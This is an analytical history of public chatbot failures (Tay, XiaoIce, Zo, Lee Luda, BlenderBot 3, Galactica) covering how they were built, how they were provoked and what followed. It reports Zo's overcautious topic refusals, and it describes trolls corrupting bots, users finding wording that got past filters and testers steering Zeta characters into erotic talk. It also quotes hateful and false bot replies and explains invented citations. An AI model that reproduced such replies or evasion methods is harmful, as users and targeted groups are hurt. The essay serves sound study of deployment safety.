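Unlike Tay, XiaoIce ran mostly on messaging services such as WeChat and QQ, where an insult reaches one person or one group. On Twitter anybody could see Tay's replies, so anyone who provoked it successfully gained an audience, including people who wanted to try it themselves. If one user in 100,000 wanted to corrupt a bot, 40 million users would include 400 such people, but in private chats each would work alone and have little to show for it. Microsoft would have learned almost nothing about what those 400 could do together in public by adding another 40 million users on WeChat. XiaoIce's success at that scale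 was strong evidence about the conditions it ran in, but it is easily mistaken for evidence about the bot.

A single comparison between the Chinese and American launches cannot show whether the difference was cultural, as Lee's wording suggests, because the language, law, platform, audience and perhaps the filters all changed. Some evidence does fit a cultural explanation. BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan and had never seen anything like Tay's first day, and the 4chan users who spent that day on Tay belonged to a particular online subculture. However, the Japanese bot, Rinna, ran on LINE, a messaging service, so the Japanese case supports a platform explanation about as well as a cultural one. XiaoIce was also on Weibo, which is public and resembles Twitter, and this counts somewhat against the platform as the whole explanation.

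XiaoIce also ran into trouble in China. *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017), citing the Financial Times, reported that in August 2017 the Chinese company Tencent took two chatbots off its messaging service, Turing Robot's BabyQ and XiaoBing, which is XiaoIce's Chinese name in Latin letters. Screenshots showed XiaoBing answering that its "China dream is to go to America".

Few people in the United States would have minded that reply, and a filter for insults and obscenities would have let it through. Politics, more than culture, matters here because it helps decide which sentences can end a launch. The bot had seemed well behaved in 2016 and was no ruder this time, but it had touched a subject on which the Chinese authorities tolerate very little. BabyQ, a different company's product, disappeared the same week, so poor engineering at Microsoft can hardly be the whole reason. Zhou and colleagues leave both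 this episode and Tay out of their table of milestones, and date the American launch to August 2016.

### Could Microsoft have seen it coming?

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argued that Microsoft could have foreseen trouble with Tay, even if nobody could have predicted the exact attack. They define learning software as any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. Ordinary software stays the same after release, and some group of people understands it well enough to explain an error, but learning software keeps changing, so its developers don't know how it will behave. Because they are aware of this, they should expect surprises and limit the damage in advance. Miller and colleagues had written in 2008 that ignorance of how such a system will behave "is itself an ethical lapse", and in 2011 that they preferred artificial agents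 to be "boringly predictable".

They also criticized how Microsoft ran what it called an experiment. Scientists who study people normally recruit volunteers and control the conditions, and a university review board would probably have objected to Tay. The critics proposed similar boards for learning software that interacts with the public, along with controlled early training, longer testing, and openness about what the developers don't understand. As a safer way to study conversation, they pointed to Candid, a social media app whose software learned to classify people's posts and held back the worst, but published nothing of its own.

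This argument depends heavily on Tay having failed because it learned. If the worst tweets came from a fixed command, Tay did what it was programmed to do, and the unpredictability of learning software had little to do with them. That weakens the philosophical case against Microsoft but strengthens the practical one, since a tester can find a fixed command before launch. People who knew nothing about Tay's design found it within six hours of the first 4chan thread, though a test team would have been smaller.

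There were also more concrete warnings than those in the ethics journals. A year earlier, Coca-Cola's account had published passages from *Mein Kampf* because it posted strangers' text automatically. Microsoft's Chinese team had a closer example in SimSimi, a bot whose users in Thailand had taught it to insult politicians in 2012. Zhou and colleagues write that they used SimSimi as the benchmark for the first XiaoIce in 2014 and that it inspired their design. People inside Microsoft had therefore studied a bot with a public record of this problem, though it is unknown whether anyone in Beijing mentioned it to Tay's developers.

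Miller and colleagues call human monitoring during the first 24 hours a minimum, and claim that it would have kept the offensive tweets from the public. That is true only if someone approves each tweet before it appears. At 100 tweets a minute and six seconds per tweet, this would take ten people reading without a pause. Microsoft could have afforded them for a day, but the chat would have been somewhat slower.

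Pandorabots, another chatbot company, had a simpler safeguard. Mind Matters (2018) quotes its head, Lauren Kunze, explaining that its bots could remember details within one conversation, but that a human supervisor had to approve anything they would use with everybody. She said trolls from 4chan had organized several attempts to corrupt its bot Mitsuku and failed. Kunze was promoting a rival product, and she gave no dates, so these attempts may have come after Tay. Human approval also would not have stopped a command that makes a bot repeat text immediately.

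Lee argued that Microsoft could not predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and that developing AI well means trying it with many people, often in public. Much of this is true, because if study participants behave better than the public, some misuse will appear only after release. But that doesn't justify first releasing a chatbot to all of Twitter, with every reply visible and no one checking them beforehand. If Microsoft had started with a thousand members of the public and asked some of them to try to misuse Tay, it might have learned the same thing from a few ugly screenshots. Lee's argument supports testing with outsiders, and he and his critics disagree less about that than it appears.

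### Zo, and what changed in the products

Microsoft's next American chatbot, Zo, also imitated a teenage girl, but it differed from Tay in two ways that outsiders could see. Entrepreneur reported that Microsoft kept Zo within Kik because Tay had failed publicly on Twitter, though Zo later appeared on Facebook Messenger too. Microsoft also programmed Zo to avoid politics and religion.

Zo still went wrong in July 2017, when it called the Quran violent in a chat with a BuzzFeed News reporter, as the outlet's *Microsoft's Chatbot Zo Calls the Quran Violent* recounts. Neowin's *Shades of Tay* quotes the exchange. When the reporter typed only the name of Sarah Palin, the Republican politician, Zo replied that people say awful things about politics, "so i don't discuss". The reporter then asked what it thought about healthcare, and Zo answered in its fourth message that most people "practise it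 peacefully but the quaran is very violent".

Zo seems to have checked the user's message for forbidden subjects, which included Palin but not healthcare, so it searched for a reply to the healthcare message and returned one about religion. A check on outgoing text might have caught that reply, but a simple word list would have missed the misspelled "quaran". The reply reads as though a person had once typed it in an argument online. So does Zo's answer to a question about Windows 10, then Microsoft's newest operating system, quoted in techpartner.news' *Microsoft's new chatbot Zo has gone rogue, slams Windows 10*: "that's why I am still on WIndows 7."

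Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Zo's offensive replies were rare and that it had taken action against them. It kept Zo running until 2019. Zo's failure was much smaller than Tay's, which suggests that Microsoft had learned more than how to guard against one trick. It had also removed most of the audience that made attacking Tay worthwhile. But the ban on topics guarded against people who raised inflammatory subjects, and the reporter had asked about healthcare. Lee had described Tay's failure as an attack, which makes it easy to overlook that a bot can offend someone who has done nothing to provoke it.

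The ban also applied to harmless messages, because a filter that reacts to a subject cannot distinguish someone baiting the bot about Islam from someone who mentions going to the mosque. Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* drew on more than a year of conversations with Zo, and a passage quoted in Mind Matters describes the bot as "overly cautious".

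Zo is also evidence on the question of culture. Like Tay, it had American users, but its conversations were private, and nothing like Tay's first day followed. That suggests the platform mattered a great deal, but it doesn't prove it, because Microsoft had also changed the filters and because bad replies in private chats mostly stay there. For example, Tay also ran on Kik and GroupMe, and hardly anyone reported what it wrote there.

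Zhou and colleagues, who built XiaoIce, also had modest expectations of filters. They describe carefully cleaned databases and hand-written replies for delicate moments, but concede that even a plain "Yes" can offend in the wrong context. They expected choosing a good reply to remain difficult for many years. They measured success by the average number of turns in a conversation, which had reached 23 for XiaoIce, but a bot can do very well on that measure while saying things its maker will regret.

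### What changed on paper

Microsoft began its written response within days, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, set out principles for bots at a developer event. A bot should augment what people can do, be trustworthy, and be "inclusive and respectful", according to Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards*. At the same event, the company announced tools for building bots into Skype, Slack and Outlook. Microsoft was inviting other developers to build chatbots in the same month that its own had failed, and it had told them very little about why it failed.

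In 2017 Microsoft created the Aether Committee, an internal ethics board with members from engineering, sales and research. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* describes it as an attempt to make Nadella's ideals more tangible. Nadella spoke about Tay again at the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*. Shepherd's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* reports him saying that the episode had "really influenced our design principles" and that the first requirement was to "foresee these attacks". He coupled this general lesson with a question about how to test for it.

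Microsoft published *Responsible Bots*, ten guidelines for developers of conversational AI, in November 2018. They advise developers to be clear about what a bot is for, to tell users that it is a bot, to hand over to a person when the bot is out of its depth, and to guard against misuse. On misuse, they recommend keeping a bot to its purpose. A bot that takes pizza orders should take pizza orders and stay away from race, religion and politics. (Microsoft's Santa, which could not cope with pizza, would have needed a different example.)

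This is sound advice for a pizza bot, which has a task to return to. It helps much less with Tay, Zo or XiaoIce, whose only task was to chat about whatever the user liked. The guidelines also can't have caused Zo to start refusing topics, because it was doing so at least 16 months before they appeared. They may have usefully passed on to others what Microsoft's developers were already doing, but that isn't evidence that they changed a product.

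The strongest claim for Tay's influence came later, from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. In a podcast interview quoted in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023), Scott called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for the company's work on safety and ethics. He said that because of this work, staff knew what they had to do to launch "with confidence", so there was less internal resistance to launching a product with OpenAI's new technology than one might imagine. Scott had a reason to tell the story this way, because the interview came out three days after Microsoft announced the new Bing. Other technology companies that had no failure like Tay also published AI principles in those years, so Microsoft might have written its own anyway. Still, a senior executive was citing Tay seven years later as a reason to feel ready, so simple forgetting is an unlikely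 explanation for whatever went wrong with Bing Chat.

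## Lee Luda in South Korea, 2020–2025

On 23 December 2020 Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot had the persona of a 20-year-old female student and attracted more than 750,000 users in about three weeks. *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* (Lee, 2021) reports that over 80% of them were teenagers. Scatter Lab suspended the bot on 12 January 2021, after complaints about hateful replies and about its use of private messages. Before Lee Luda, the company had no famous chatbot failure of its own, but it could have learned from Microsoft's. It later rebuilt the bot under the same leaders, so the case also gives some evidence on whether a firm learns from its own failure.

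### How private messages became replies

Scatter Lab's founders had been collecting people's messages for years. In 2011 Kim Jong-yoon, the chief executive, was testing Text At, a service that used a person's messages to estimate how much someone else liked them. Hwang Seong-gu, who joined in 2012 as co-founder and chief technology officer, describes this in Yozm IT's interview *황성구 스캐터랩 CTO*. A later app, Science of Love, judged the affection between partners from their conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging app. By submitting these conversations, users also handed over messages from people who may never have heard of the app.

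Scatter Lab trained Luda's models on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from about 600,000 users of the two apps. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it also built a database of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. Luda picked its replies from this database.

*이루다 Overview* (Yoon, 2023), a survey from Hanyang University, explains how Luda chose its replies. The first version was based on XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, but the developers then simplified the design to two steps. The program represented meanings as lists of numbers and used these to retrieve stored sentences that suited the conversation. A language model trained only on chat then ranked the candidates, and Luda sent the highest-ranked one. Luda sounded like a young Korean woman because young Korean women had written the stored sentences. The developers had removed duplicates, poor sentences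 and lines that didn't fit the persona.

Before the launch, Scatter Lab tested Luda with about 2,000 people for six months. Kim told Chea (*Lee Lu-da 2.0*, 2021) that staff picked biased and violent words out of these conversations and banned Luda from using them. He conceded that this was insufficient, because the banned words came from conversations with 2,000 people, while 820,000 eventually talked to the bot.

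Suppose one user in 10,000 finds a certain way to make a bot say something vile. A group of 2,000 has about an 18% chance of including at least one such person, while a group of 820,000 would include about 82. Jeon Chang-bae, who chairs the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, said the developers should have run sufficient simulations and beta tests. They had run a long test, but with few people, and Kim does not mention anyone whose job was to attack the bot.

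### Hostile remarks

When asked about lesbians, Luda answered, "I hate them, they are creepy." It called public transport seats reserved for pregnant women "disgusting". When a user asked what it would do if it were disabled, it replied "I'd rather die", as Moon Hee-chul (2021) reported in *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster*. It also used a Korean racial slur for Black people, according to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021).

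A word list should have caught the slur, but most of the other replies contain no obvious word to ban. "I really hate it" would be harmless as an answer to a question about cockroaches, and is hateful here only because the user had just asked about lesbians. A filter therefore has to consider the question and the reply together. Kim later gave the similar example of "I don't like that person," which is harmless in one context and discriminatory in another.

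Luda's hostile remarks resemble Tay's but probably had a different source. Many of Tay's worst tweets seem to have repeated what a user had just typed. Luda selected its replies from a database of existing sentences, so the hostile lines, or harmless ones that became hostile in a new context, were already there at launch.

### Sexual abuse of the persona

Users also tried to draw Luda into sexual conversations. They posted screenshots on community boards under titles such as "How to make Luda a sex slave", according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021). Some boasted that they had trained the bot to talk this way. But Kim said Luda did not immediately learn from its conversations, so these users had more likely found wording that got past the filter.

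Luda's users talked to it in private, then found an audience by sharing screenshots elsewhere. This complicates an apparent lesson of Tay and Zo, that a bot is much safer in private chats because people who provoke it have no audience. Private messaging may still have slowed the controversy, since it took about two weeks to erupt and Tay's took hours.

Lee Jae-woong, a former chief executive of the car-sharing company Socar, asked why the developers had made Luda a young woman, when young women are frequent targets of sexual harassment in South Korea. Kim replied that people abuse male and female bots in much the same way, and that the female version had simply been ready first. He later pointed out that women in their twenties and thirties had developed Luda. That answers the accusation that misogynists designed it, but women can also build a persona that attracts harassment.

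Kim said he had expected the controversy, because Scatter Lab's earlier services had made it obvious that people would behave badly towards a bot. Years earlier, De Angeli and Carpenter had described the same kind of sexual talk in Jabberwacky's conversations.

### Personal data in replies and on GitHub

Luda exposed personal data, which Tay had not done. When a user asked for its home address, Luda gave a real person's address. Press reports also described replies containing names and bank account numbers.

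Kim disputed much of this. He told Chea that Scatter Lab had removed "all the letters and numbers" from the database, and that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were manipulated or pieced together. If by letters he meant the Latin alphabet, this would have removed phone numbers and most passwords but left names and places written in Korean. The regulator had already found in April 2021 that the company had trained its models without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. Both statements could be true, because the training data and the reply database were separate, but Kim's statement doesn't explain the address.

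Scatter Lab also exposed messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code. From October 2019, more than a year before Luda's launch, anyone could read test samples that the company had published there with its models. The regulator counted 1,431 sentences, which included 22 first names, 34 locations, and details of people's gender and relationships. Cho's *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy* gives the company's own figure as about 1,700 (Iruda is another spelling of Luda). The company explained that software had removed real names automatically but had missed some. This leak did not depend on anything Luda said, and the company could have prevented it by reading the samples before publishing them.

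### What Scatter Lab knew about Tay

Kim certainly knew about Tay by 8 January 2021, when he answered public questions on the company's blog. He said Luda was not a repeat of Tay because it would "not immediately apply the conversation with the users" to its learning. He evidently concluded from Tay that a bot should not learn from strangers while it is running. Most retellings of Tay suggest the same lesson, and Luda's design followed it, but this offered no protection against sentences already in the database.

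There seems to be no record of Scatter Lab commenting on Tay before the launch. Its engineers had based an early version on XiaoIce, so they had presumably heard of Tay, XiaoIce's American counterpart. Microsoft's post on Tay was also public, but it would have been of limited use because it described neither the attack nor the missing test.

Scatter Lab had a South Korean precedent in SimSimi, a bot that repeated insults its users had taught it. A Korean newspaper commentary, *Bracing for the AI era*, cited both Tay and SimSimi as earlier cases. SimSimi had also inspired XiaoIce, whose design then served as a model for Luda. The technique can easily be traced from one company to the next, but there is no sign that information about the abuse was passed on with it.

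By Kim's own account, Scatter Lab was not simply ignorant of the risk, even if nobody there had heard of Tay or SimSimi. He gave that account after the trouble began, and people often believe in hindsight that they expected what happened. But the pilot and the list of banned words show that the company had anticipated offensive replies to some extent, though it underestimated how many ways users would find to produce them.

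### The regulator's decision

Scatter Lab changed its position quickly in January 2021. On 8 January, Kim was still defending Luda as a work in progress that would learn to socialize. By 11 January, the company was having outside lawyers review its statement and considering a suspension, as Hwang reported in *'AI Iruda' Developer, "Considering Temporary Service Suspension"... Statement Scheduled for This Afternoon*. On 13 January, it apologized for its handling of data but maintained that its users' consent raised "no legal issue", and said it would delete data only for those who asked. Two days later, it announced that it would discard Luda's whole database and conversation model once the investigations ended, according to Koo in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

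On 28 April 2021, South Korea's data regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, announced penalties of 103.3 million won (then about $92,900) for eight violations. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) divides this into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million. The penalties were the first South Korea had imposed on a company for indiscriminate use of personal data in AI.

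The main dispute was over consent. The privacy policies of Text At and Science of Love mentioned "new service development", and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement. The commission ruled that users could not have known from those words that a chatbot would learn from their private messages and repeat them. The commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that "even the experts did not agree" about the case, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Scatter Lab's legal position may therefore have been more defensible in January than it looked after the April ruling.

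The company had also collected data on about 200,000 children under 14 without a parent's consent: 48,000 through Text At, 120,000 through Science of Love and 39,000 through Luda. Luda's figure stands out because the bot had been open for only three weeks. If the 750,000 users are the right comparison, about one in twenty was under 14. Scatter Lab's other violations included processing information about people's sex lives without separate consent and keeping the data of users who had left (Jo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*).

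All the violations Jo lists concern personal data. The commission, which enforces a privacy law, did not penalize the remarks about lesbians and disabled people that had caused most of the outrage.

### The class action

Users of Science of Love were already preparing a lawsuit when Scatter Lab apologized on 13 January 2021. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs on 12 June 2025, awarding them up to 400,000 won each (Hogan Lovells, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*).

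Scatter Lab argued that it had sufficiently pseudonymized the data by removing or replacing identifying details, and that training a chatbot was scientific research, for which the law does not require consent. The court rejected both arguments and found that the company had not obtained clear, meaningful consent.

The commission's penalties come to about 172 won for each of the 600,000 users. The highest court award per person is more than 2,000 times that, but only people who sued can collect an award, and the judgment came more than four years after the launch. Scatter Lab has appealed, and no appeal ruling seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

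### Luda 2.0

Scatter Lab began rebuilding Luda within months. By August 2021, the company said it had erased the old databases and was asking Science of Love users for consent again under new terms. Three people would check whether a sentence was discriminatory, since one person's judgement might not be enough.

The largest change was that Luda 2.0, which the company officially launched in October 2022, writes its replies with a language model instead of selecting them. The new model has 2.3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, compared with 130 million in the old one. It also takes in the time, information from the user's profile, and up to 30 turns of conversation, twice as many as before.

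A generated reply is less likely than a retrieved one to be a message that a real person sent to a partner, so Scatter Lab's choice of a generative model reduced its privacy problem. The company still had to pseudonymize the data, because a language model can memorize and reproduce parts of its training text. The choice also made offensive replies harder to control. Yoon lists control as an advantage of the older method, because developers can remove bad sentences from a database, whereas they have to train a generative model to behave safely.

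Scatter Lab said it would test the new bot on members of the public before the relaunch. In a random sample, 99.56% of Luda 2.0's replies were safe, against a target of 99%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. Even at that rate, a popular bot would produce many unsafe replies. The first Luda had exchanged 70 million chats by 11 January 2021, and if each was a single reply, 0.44% of them would be about 308,000 unsafe replies. A random sample also consists mostly of ordinary conversation, so it is a poor measure of how the bot responds to people who are trying to corrupt it.

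Scatter Lab did more about abusive users than it had in 2020. It added a model to detect abuse and a system of penalties. It also offered Luda through its own messaging app, Nutty, where it could presumably enforce the penalties more easily than on Facebook.

The relaunch seems to have gone well. The Asia Business Daily's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* reports 2 million users in November 2023, when the company also had a male bot, Kang Daon. Moon Joon-hyun's long account of the company, *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens* (2025), mentions no second scandal over Luda. This is weaker evidence than an independent test would be, but the first Luda lasted less than three weeks.

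### Guidance for other Korean companies

Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* calls the affair a pivotal moment that began a nationwide debate about AI ethics. The government's first ethical standards date from December 2020, the month Luda launched, so the affair didn't produce them. But Cha's *Controversy Over Hate and Racist Remarks* reported in May 2021 that plans to put such principles into practice had followed the affair.

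Two checklists were more specific. With its decision against Scatter Lab, the privacy commission announced a self-checklist and on-site advice for companies that develop or run AI services. In August 2022 the science ministry and two public institutes announced an ethics checklist for chatbots, and Scatter Lab based its abuse detection and penalties on it. The company took part in the announcement, so its experience may have helped shape the checklist. A Korean developer in 2022 could find much more practical help than Microsoft had offered after Tay, although the existence of a checklist doesn't show whether developers used it.

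### Law, publicity and survival

Scatter Lab learned from its failure. It changed where its replies came from, asked for consent again and began to detect abusive users. Kim and Hwang ran the company before and after, so they did not have to pass the lesson on to new leaders. The case is consistent with the idea that keeping the same leaders helps, but it can't show what would have happened if they had left.

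Publicity seems to have forced the first steps. The company suspended Luda and promised to discard its database more than three months before the commission ruled, while insisting that it had done nothing illegal. Fear of the law may also have played a part, since investigators had already visited its office and a lawsuit was in preparation. Publicity also better explains the company's work on hateful replies, because the commission had imposed no penalty for them. The law probably mattered more to the changes on consent. The company had offered deletion on request in January, and it presented users with new terms after the ruling.

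The need to survive best explains why Scatter Lab's effort was so thorough. Microsoft could retire Tay and carry on, but Scatter Lab "nearly collapsed", in Moon's words. "We could not afford another mistake," its lawyer, Ha Joo-young, told Moon. Kim gave a different reason for continuing, saying that lonely users had written to say how much they missed Luda. He may well have meant it, but a company with a failing product has a strong incentive to remember such letters.

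Scatter Lab's next product suggests that the company learned a narrower lesson than the success of Luda 2.0 implies. In 2024 it launched Zeta, an app in which users talk to fictional characters, many of them romantic. By August 2025 Zeta had about 900,000 monthly users, most of them probably under 20. The app stores rated it 12+, although Scatter Lab said it banned children under 14 and applied a 15+ standard to content. The Korea Herald's testers easily steered one character, a shy transfer student called Ha-rin, into erotic exchanges that stopped short of explicit pornography. Ha conceded that the filters were imperfect and said no system could be flawless with 2.3 billion conversations a month.

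Scatter Lab had known since Luda that teenagers would use its bots and that users would push the bots towards sex. Yet it often shows Zeta's users two possible replies and trains the model on the one they choose, which rewards whatever they find most engaging. Lee Sun-goo, who studies technology policy at Yonsei University, told Moon that existing privacy law could deal with Luda, but that such rules cannot deal with sexualized roleplay or overuse by adolescents. As of 2025, Zeta had mainly brought Scatter Lab users, and the company had changed most in the areas where Luda's failure had led to penalties or public anger.

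## Meta's BlenderBot 3 and Galactica, 2022

In July 2021, thirteen months before Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3, Emily Dinan and colleagues at the company and elsewhere published a detailed account of how such a launch could go wrong. They named one kind of failure after Tay, cited Lee Luda as a recent case, and set out steps for deciding whether and how to release a chatbot. BlenderBot 3's developers used the paper and asked Dinan for advice. Meta's launches in 2022 still went badly, which suggests that knowledge inside a company is not enough to prevent a repeat.

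### The warning from inside Meta

Dinan and colleagues sorted unsafe replies into three effects. In the *Instigator (Tay) effect*, the bot itself produces harmful content. In the *Yea-sayer (ELIZA) effect*, it agrees with something harmful that the user has said, or answers it badly. They named this effect after ELIZA because that program turned users' own words back at them. In their example, a tester wrote to Microsoft's Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, and Zo answered "Heck women:(". In the *Impostor effect*, the bot gives unsafe advice where a mistake can injure someone. A person in one study told Apple's voice assistant, Siri, that they were taking the painkiller OxyContin and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the person took this to mean that they could drink until then.

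The paper suggested that better data and models might reduce the Instigator effect. To avoid the other two, a bot has to recognize a dangerous situation, which is harder. A word list is not enough, as with Luda's replies, because "I agree with you!" is hateful only as a reply to something hateful.

None of the three effects covers plain falsehood, such as naming the wrong president or inventing a book. The Impostor effect comes closest, but the paper discusses it mainly in connection with medical advice, emergencies and self-harm.

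The paper lists eight things to consider in release decisions: the intended use, the audience, the likely impact, tests of that impact, outside views, access policies, transparency, and user feedback. It then describes a hypothetical research team that wants to put a chatbot demo on a website. The team might first try the demo on a smaller group that resembles the intended audience. It might admit only a small number of people above a certain age, require a password, and close the demo once a set number of people have used it. If a new kind of harm appeared, the team could withdraw access until it had corrected the model.

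A team could take Dinan and colleagues' advice seriously and still launch a chatbot. They wrote that their framework was not meant to be prescriptive, or to block beneficial work "except in extreme circumstances". They also pointed out that caution can hinder research. Google had cited safety as a reason for not offering a public demo of its Meena chatbot, and it had not released the model either, so other researchers could hardly reproduce the experiments.

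### How BlenderBot 3 worked

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. It built the chatbot by further training OPT-175B, its own 175-billion-parameter language model, on conversations and related tasks (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022, *BlenderBot 3*).

The model handled each message in several steps, with a code specifying each one. It first decided whether to search the web. If so, it wrote a query, a search engine returned pages, and the model copied a relevant passage. It also decided whether to consult its long-term memory, a store of short notes on the conversation. From the message "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!" it might have saved the note "I have a black cat." It then wrote a reply based on the conversation and whatever it had retrieved.

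To reduce hallucination, the developers had BlenderBot 3 copy passages from web pages in its search results, but Shuster and colleagues noted that this could introduce outdated or incorrect information. In one test, people compared BlenderBot 3's answers about recent news with those of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model. They judged BlenderBot 3's answer more current in 82% of the comparisons but more truthful in only 51%.

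BlenderBot 3 also had an output filter. A classifier and a word list checked both the user's message and the bot's draft reply, and if either seemed unsafe, the bot changed the subject. This resembled the method that had worked best in earlier research reviewed by Dinan and colleagues. For self-harm and medical subjects such as covid, the developers had written replies in advance.

BlenderBot 3 did not learn from users in real time, according to a footnote in the paper, although the subtitle describes it as an agent that "continually learns". Users could mark a reply with a thumbs up or down and give a reason for disliking it. Meta planned to train a new version on this feedback and study that version's safety before releasing it. The developers cited Tay as an example of what hostile users can do, and they had studied how to learn from feedback when some of it comes from trolls. On a test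 in which half the users were trolls, the error rate was 31% with ordinary training and 12% with the best method, which considered each user's whole record as well as the individual message.

### What Meta knew before the announcement

The developers tested BlenderBot 3 without its filter, using tools that Dinan and colleagues had released with their paper. In harmless conversation, the tools flagged 1.1% of its replies as unsafe. When the user's messages were unsafe and designed to provoke the bot, they flagged 27.8%, compared with 16.1% for the first BlenderBot, from 2020. Another test checked whether the bot would go along with hateful statements. A classifier flagged 42.6% of the new model's replies as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the old one's.

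Shuster and colleagues concluded that the new model was largely safer than the earlier ones they tested. That is fair for ordinary conversation, but on these figures the new model did worse with hostile users, who are most likely to cause a scandal. The filter would have stopped many of the unsafe replies before the public saw them. Still, Meta knew the filter had a lot to catch, and the paper includes examples of users getting past it.

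Meta also ran a trial on the public website, using limited advertising to attract its first users. The trial produced about 24,000 bot messages, 9,197 of them from the 175-billion-parameter version. Users flagged 0.16% of that version's messages, or about 15, as rude or inappropriate.

The users were much ruder. Paid reviewers judged 31% of the human messages they examined to be bad, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all the messages examined, to be rude or inappropriate. Dinan and colleagues had cited an estimate that between 5% and 30% of users' messages to such bots are abusive, so Meta could expect tens of thousands of rude messages if the demo became popular.

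### Offensive replies and a demo that stayed online

The bad replies appeared within a weekend. Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, posted screenshots in which BlenderBot 3 claimed that Donald Trump was still president. According to Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, another screenshot appeared to show it saying that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". It also told people it was a Christian and seemed unaware that it was a chatbot. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, adds that it claimed to be a plumber and called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both "a good businessman" and "too creepy and manipulative".

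The remark about Jews contains no slur or curse, so a word list would not catch it. The claim about Trump may have come from an old web page or from training data written before 2021. Without the preceding messages and the bot's search results, it is hard to tell whether the antisemitic remark was an Instigator failure or a Yea-sayer failure.

Joelle Pineau, who ran fundamental AI research at Meta, replied on 8 August in a note that Meta AI (2022) added to its launch announcement. She called the offensive replies "painful to see" but argued that public demos were necessary for building robust conversational systems. The company had already collected 70,000 conversations. Users had to be over 18, acknowledge that the bot was for research and entertainment only and might make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke it into offensive ones on purpose.

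Such conditions are a useful warning, but they do little to prevent abuse. Anyone who wants to provoke the bot can accept them and do it anyway, including a reporter who thinks the public should know what it says.

Pineau also reported that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 bot messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. That makes about 286 inappropriate messages in the first few days, any one of which could be enough for a newspaper story.

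The true number may well have been higher, because only a quarter of participants had given feedback. If 260,000 was the total number of bot messages, and the other three-quarters received inappropriate replies just as often, there would have been over 1,100 such replies. Users who agreed with an antisemitic reply would also have had no reason to flag it, and those who had asked for one might have been pleased. Like the safety score for Luda 2.0, a low rate of flags is weak evidence of how the bot treated the worst subjects.

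Meta kept the demo up because its purpose was to collect conversations, including bad ones. Meta AI had written in the launch announcement that the demo was "also part of the research". It had said that the bot could be offensive, so the screenshots did not contradict its promises. Unlike Tay, the bot also did not post its replies in public. Meyer noted that limiting the demo to the United States probably spared Meta trouble in countries with stricter speech laws, such as Germany, where courts do not tolerate Holocaust denial.

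BlenderBot 3 is a borderline deployment failure, because Meta neither withdrew the bot nor quite apologized. The harm was familiar. The AI Incident Database's entry for BlenderBot 3, *Incident 278*, lists Tay first among similar incidents, which a program identified by comparing the texts. The entry contains three reports, compared with 28 for Tay. Meyer observed that what got Tay withdrawn was now accepted as a necessary part of training, and thought this "actually fair enough".

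The developers also said they had followed the framework of Dinan and colleagues, and they did follow much of it. They set an age limit, ran a trial, published the model's weaknesses, and gave users a way to report bad replies. But they did not limit the number of users. The announcement invited every adult in the country, and the bot had 70,000 conversations within days. A cap would not have made the bot's replies less antisemitic, but fewer people would have seen those replies before the developers had studied them. Because the cap was only a suggestion in the framework, Meta could leave it out and still truthfully say that it had followed the advice.

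### Why Galactica made up papers

On 15 November 2022, 102 days after BlenderBot 3, Meta released Galactica, a language model for science. It was more a text generator than a chatbot. A user typed a question or some text, and it wrote an answer or a continuation. Meta's Papers with Code team developed it, and its paper shares no authors with BlenderBot 3's.

In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model trained on carefully chosen text could outperform models trained on unfiltered text from the internet. Papers, 48 million of them, made up 83% of their text, and the rest included computer code, encyclopedias and databases of chemicals and proteins. The largest version had 120 billion parameters and was trained on the whole collection about four times.

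In some ways this worked very well. When the team asked for 434 well-known equations by name, Galactica wrote 68.2% correctly, compared with 49.0% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

Galactica could not look things up. Its parameters held traces of millions of documents mixed together. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that a model that stores knowledge this way may blend separate pieces of information. They added that the same property lets it make connections between them, which they hoped scientists would use it for.

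This problem is easiest to see in citations. In the training text, the team wrote every reference as a paper's title and an author's surname between special markers. When Galactica generated text, it produced an opening marker where a scientist would probably cite something, then predicted a title and a surname piece by piece, without checking whether the paper existed. The most probable words are usually the real title if thousands of other papers cite the work, but on an obscure subject they may be a title that merely sounds right, followed by the name of somebody who works in the field.

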